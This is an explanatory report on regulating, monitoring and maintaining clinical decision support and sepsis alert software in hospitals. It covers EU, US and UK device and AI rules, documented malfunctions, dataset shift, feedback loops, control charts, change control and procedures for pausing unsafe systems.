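An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above before it is sold. A literal reading of Rule 11 could put a sepsis alert in class III, because a missed case can be fatal. Under EU guidance, the class also depends on how strongly the output drives a decision, so software that only prompts staff to review a patient may belong in a lower class. A product that is exempt in the United States, such as one that matches a patient's record to treatment guidelines, could still need a notified body's assessment in Europe.

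The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs independent assessment. Most AI software that suggests diagnoses will therefore be high-risk. Manufacturers will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and logs, give users clear instructions, and test accuracy and cybersecurity. They will also have to design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals will have to assign competent, trained staff to that oversight.

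These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the main dates are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, but not the high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III |
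| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so software that ranks these patients by urgency could have to meet the duties eight months earlier than other diagnostic software.

One reason for the delay is that technical standards are not ready. A manufacturer that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

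The duties could change again before they take effect. The European Union has given the European Commission power to limit AI Act requirements where product law already provides equal protection. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make a larger change by moving medical devices to a different section of the AI Act, where the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. Legislators would instead have to write any such requirements into device law.

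Manufacturers would then follow one main set of rules instead of two, but the specific duties on automation bias and human oversight could become weaker or take effect later. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, asks for more guidance on the current framework instead of changes to it. The European Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position on the wider device reform, which is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that this position largely keeps the Commission's proposal.

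### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's device rules are still based on older EU directives and have no equivalent of Rule 11, so some decision support that would be class IIa or higher in the EU can be class I. Its manufacturer can declare that the product meets the rules and register it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) without an independent assessment. Software that allows direct diagnosis or monitors vital processes is in a higher class and needs an independent assessment. The MHRA has proposed moving more software into the higher classes. Great Britain also accepts many devices that already meet EU rules.

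Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so the Commission's reform could change the requirements there but not in the rest of the UK. Suppliers to the NHS in England must also consider the clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160, which cover health software whether or not it is a medical device.

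## Keeping a system safe after it goes live

A regulator clears software as the manufacturer tested it, but the hospital that installs it keeps changing. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), which covers six Canadian hospitals, describes how models degrade silently under dataset shift, as patients, scanners and clinical practice change. Fixed rules can also fail when conditions around them change.

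### How a tested system goes wrong

The best-documented failures involve simple rules. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

| What changed | Effect | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| The record system's internal code for amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug | A reminder to test thyroid function stopped appearing for new users of the drug | 9,774 missing reminders in over three years |
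| Someone added two blank conditions to a rule, probably by mistake | A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead stopped appearing | 176,708 missing in 850 days |
| A software upgrade | Many reminders appeared for the wrong patients, including a mammogram for a two-month-old boy | 859,182 extra within days |
| A drug classification service failed after a restart | The system suggested aspirin or a similar drug to patients already taking one | 69,592 extra in 19 days |

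The same reminder can appear many times for one patient, so the number of patients affected was far lower than these totals suggest. Staff quickly reported the extra reminders, but nobody noticed the missing ones for years. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the thyroid reminders declined slowly instead of stopping at once. Wright discovered the fault by chance when the reminder did not appear during a demonstration.

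The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only nine through ongoing testing. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but it suggests that many hospitals depend on staff to notice when an alert fails to appear.

A change in patients can affect a learned model even when the software works. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared alerts from the first Epic model before and after COVID-19 arrived. Within three weeks of the first case, the number of hospital patients had fallen by 35%, but daily alerts had risen by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled operations cannot explain the whole increase, because the share would have risen only to about 14% even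 if all the patients who left had been without alerts. The remaining patients were also sicker on average. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The University of Michigan nevertheless paused its alerts after nurses complained that there were too many.

The effects of laboratory changes are harder to predict. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients in Toronto to test a model that predicts death in hospital. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, without causing a detectable shift in the data. At another hospital, staff changed how many BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) they ordered. This did shift the data, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory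 disease.

Charting habits can distort the outcomes a hospital uses to judge a system. This probably happened at the English trust where deaths seemed to rise after it introduced a new record system. There seems to be no well-documented case of new bedside monitors causing decision support to fail, although different oximeters can give different readings for the same patient.

Small changes can add up over the years and make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model built on intensive-care records from 2008–2010 and applied it to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and gave seven more false alarms than in the earlier period.

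### Old rules that keep running

A rule can keep working as designed after the medical advice behind it has changed. Many record systems warn doctors not to give cephalosporins, a group of antibiotics, to patients with a penicillin allergy, although the risk of a reaction is low. *Evaluating the Impact of Penicillin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert Removal on Antibiotic Prescribing* (Miller, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Montefiore Health System in New York removed this warning only in June 2024.

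*Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use* shows that the warning affected treatment. The study covered 4,398,792 patients at two sites, one of which removed the warning. Cephalosporin use among patients with a penicillin allergy then rose at that site, relative to similar patients at the other site and to patients without the allergy. The study concerned a drug warning, but a rule that suggests a sepsis diagnosis could also stay in use after its guideline changes. For example, a hospital might keep using the original SOFA score after new sepsis criteria adopt SOFA-2.

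Even advanced hospitals struggle to keep their rules up to date, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*. Each rule therefore needs an owner who checks for changes to the guideline it is based on.

### When successful treatment makes alerts look wrong

Monitoring is harder when the system changes the events it predicts. Suppose a model flags patients with falling blood pressure and rising lactate because many of them go into septic shock. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have this pattern. Before the hospital turns on the alert, 40 of these 100 go into shock, as do 18 of the other 900. Once the alert is on, staff treat all 100 early and prevent 30 of the 40 cases.

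| | Alert off | Alert on |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into shock | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who go into shock | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 69% | 36% |

The model has not changed and 30 patients have avoided shock, but both measures suggest that its accuracy has fallen sharply. If developers retrain it on the new records, it will learn that the pattern carries a 10% risk. With an alert threshold of 20%, it would stop flagging patients who have the pattern. Staff might then stop treating them early, and the number going into shock could rise back to as many as 40 in every 100.

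*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a victim of its own success. It also describes the opposite problem, a prediction that makes itself come true. In its invented example, a model gives transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. Doctors therefore deny them a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, and the patients die. After retraining on those deaths, the model puts similar patients' chance of survival at zero.

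Sepsis alerts can change care in ways that make them look less or more accurate than they are. Early treatment after an alert may prevent the organ failure that would have made the alert count as correct. An alert can also prompt the orders that many studies use to identify sepsis, making the alert more likely to count as correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* acknowledges that this second effect may have occurred in its data.

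#### Finding the true outcome

The strongest method is to randomise wards to visible or silent alerts, as SCREEN did. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but note that they can be expensive and take years, during which the model may become outdated. A hospital may also be unwilling to silence an alert it believes saves lives.

Clinicians can also review a sample of alerts, using only the information available when each one appeared. They can then judge whether the patient was already infected and deteriorating, even if the patient later recovered. For example, antibiotics may prevent shock, but an earlier chest X-ray would still show the pneumonia. Reviewers may disagree about borderline cases, so at least two should review each alert independently.

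Hospitals also need to review patients who had no alert. At Michigan, about 2% of unflagged patients had sepsis, so a random sample of 200 would contain only about four cases. Reviewing more patients who scored just below the threshold or later received antibiotics would find more missed cases. The hospital would then need to weight the results to allow for the uneven sampling.

When retraining a system, developers can use prediction under intervention, which estimates what would happen to a patient with or without a particular treatment. This requires data from trials or strong assumptions about why some patients received treatment and others did not. If staff treated every flagged patient, the records contain no similar untreated patients for comparison.

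### What to monitor

Stanford Health Care's monitoring framework covers whether the system is running properly, is still accurate, and still benefits patients and clinicians. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each monitoring plan specify what to measure, when to review it, who is responsible, and what that person should do if the result changes. For a sepsis alert, the measures might be as follows.

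| Measure | What to track | Example of a change to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Input rates | How many patients have each reading, and how old the readings are | Lactate results halve overnight |
| Alert rate | The share of patients with an alert each day, by ward | The share doubles in three weeks |
| Positive predictive value | The share of reviewed alerts that were correct | It falls from 13% to 8% |
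| Calibration | Predicted risk compared with the share who had sepsis | Only 10% of patients given a 20% risk had sepsis |
| Subgroup results | Accuracy by age, sex, ethnicity and type of illness | Sensitivity falls only among patients with cancer |
| Overrides | How many correct and incorrect alerts staff dismiss, and why | Staff dismiss more of the correct alerts |

Input and alert rates are available the same day because they do not depend on a final diagnosis. Accuracy measures may take weeks, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that reliable diagnoses are sometimes impossible to obtain. It also warns that stable overall accuracy can hide poor results in one group. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those linked to how common sepsis was, but later changes could affect groups differently.

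*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate statistical tests for changes in data and losses of accuracy. A hospital may admit more young patients without its model becoming less accurate. A new treatment might make the model's predictions wrong while every input looks normal.

### When a change should trigger a review

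A control chart plots a measure over time and marks the range expected from ordinary variation. For the share of patients with an alert, the usual limits are:

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the normal share and n is the number of patients that day. If a hospital has 400 patients and 9% normally have an alert, the limits are about 4.7% and 13.3%. A day at 21%, the average in the COVID-19 study, would trigger a review. Eight consecutive days on the same side of the average can also trigger a review, which helps detect smaller, lasting changes.

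This formula assumes that patients are independent and all days are alike, but the same patients may trigger alerts for several days, and weekends differ from weekdays. Limits based on the hospital's own past variation are safer. The hospital also needs to keep the original baseline, because if it recalculates the average every month, a slow decline like that of the amiodarone reminders may never cross a limit.

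Too many charts can cause alert fatigue among the people who monitor the system. With the usual limits, a stable measure gives a false signal on about 0.27% of days, so a team that checks 50 independent charts daily would get about one false signal a week. The team should therefore reserve urgent responses for the measures most closely tied to patient safety.

Subasri and colleagues used a test that does not require outcomes and instead compares the pattern of model outputs over the latest 14 days with the pattern in earlier data. In their simulation, retraining when this test detected a shift worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. They report that retraining this way raised the AUROC by 0.44 during COVID-19 compared with an unchanged model. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model must have scored 0.56 or less, little better than guessing, if the figure is correct. This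 seems unlikely, and the figure may be an error.

When monitoring of the system signals a problem, the team should investigate before retraining the model. If lactate results have disappeared because the laboratory changed a code, retraining would adapt the model to their absence when the hospital could simply repair the connection. The team should check the data feed first, then look for changes in patients or clinical practice, and only then consider a new threshold or model.

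### Controlling changes to rules and models

A hospital needs to know which version of a rule was running when a patient was harmed. At Brigham and Women's, staff kept the change log by hand in a separate database, and it had no entry for the faulty edit to the lead rule. An automatic log existed but did not work properly, so investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had changed.

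A useful version record would list the guideline and recommendation the rule is based on, the exact code and drug lists, the reason for each change, who approved it, and when it went live. *Guide to clinical practice guidelines* cites standards saying that guidelines should include the publication date, the date of the evidence review and a proposed date for the next review. Software could copy these dates into the record and remind the rule's owner when a review is due.

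Before a new version goes live, the hospital should run regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything that used to work. Staff run the old and new versions on the same stored patient records and explain every difference in the results. Including a record of a two-year-old with no lead test would have revealed the fault in the lead rule. Wright and colleagues recommend repeating these tests after major software upgrades and having someone other than the rule's author run them.

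Testing with stored cases would not have revealed the amiodarone fault if those cases still contained the old drug code. The hospital also needs to create new test patients through the same screens that clinicians use, so that the test includes current codes and connections.

#### Planned updates to regulated models

In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three parts:

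- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for making and testing them, including the data and the results required
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

For a sepsis model, a plan might allow yearly retraining on records from new hospitals if sensitivity stays above a set level in every major patient group. Extending the model from adults to children would normally need a new submission because it changes the intended use. The plan would also have to deal with the feedback problem, in which a retrained model could pass its test because the old alerts had helped to protect the patients in both the training and test records.

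The FDA's controls for sepsis software include management after sale, but hospitals still need to do their own checks. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. A hospital should find out about each update in advance and run the new version silently before clinicians rely on it.

### Failure and shutdown

When the whole record system fails, staff can return to paper observation charts and add up NEWS2 by hand. They need printed charts on each ward, a recent list of high-risk patients, and someone responsible for making sure observations continue. Regular practice also helps staff keep skills they may lose when software does the work. Once the system returns, staff should enter the paper readings with the time each was taken.

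A partial failure can be more dangerous than a complete one because the rest of the screen looks normal. If the sepsis model stops receiving laboratory results, the display should show that the score is unavailable and when it became unavailable. The hospital can also run an artificial patient's data through the system every hour and notify the technical team if the expected alert does not appear.

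Someone must have the authority to turn off an unsafe system at any hour. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends a named steward for each model and a safety board that can pause, recalibrate or retire it. A sensible arrangement would let the clinician on call pause the alert immediately but require the board to approve turning it back on. Before the pause takes effect, wards must know which manual checks replace the alert, especially if the hospital stopped its older sepsis screening when it installed the software.

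Faults need to be easy to report because the people who see them may not be the people who can fix them. Wright and colleagues found that users often knew about malfunctions when safety leaders and developers did not. NHS England advises hospitals to tell users how to report problems with a system's advice. The clinical safety officer can then update the hazard log and decide whether to pause the system. Staff can also report patient safety incidents through a national NHS service and faults in medical devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

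If a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death, an American hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. Hospitals must normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. These duties do not cover decision support that is exempt from device regulation, so a hospital needs its own reporting arrangement with the supplier.

An incident report should include the readings the software received, their times, the score, the software version and what the clinician saw. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording inputs, outputs and errors with synchronised timestamps so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Staff should also report alerts that failed to appear.

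### How many hospitals monitor their models

Most American hospitals that use predictive models say they check them after installation, but many do not check all of them. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used such models in 2024. Among those hospitals:

| Type of check | Any models | Most or all models | Respondent did not know |
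|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said they did no monitoring after installation, but nearly one in five respondents did not know. This is worrying because the survey usually went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. The figures include models for billing and scheduling, and they rely on hospitals' own descriptions, so a yearly accuracy check and a daily control chart could both count as monitoring.

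*New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, University of Minnesota, 2025) reports, from 2023 data, that fewer than half of hospitals using these tools had tested them for bias. Chang and colleagues put the figure at 73% for the same year, but only 44% had tested most or all of their models, which may explain the difference.

Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. They already had people with the necessary skills. Hospitals that buy a model may have nobody who can tell whether a fall in accuracy comes from a broken data feed, a change in patients or successful treatment. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that give each model a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist,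 but says most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.
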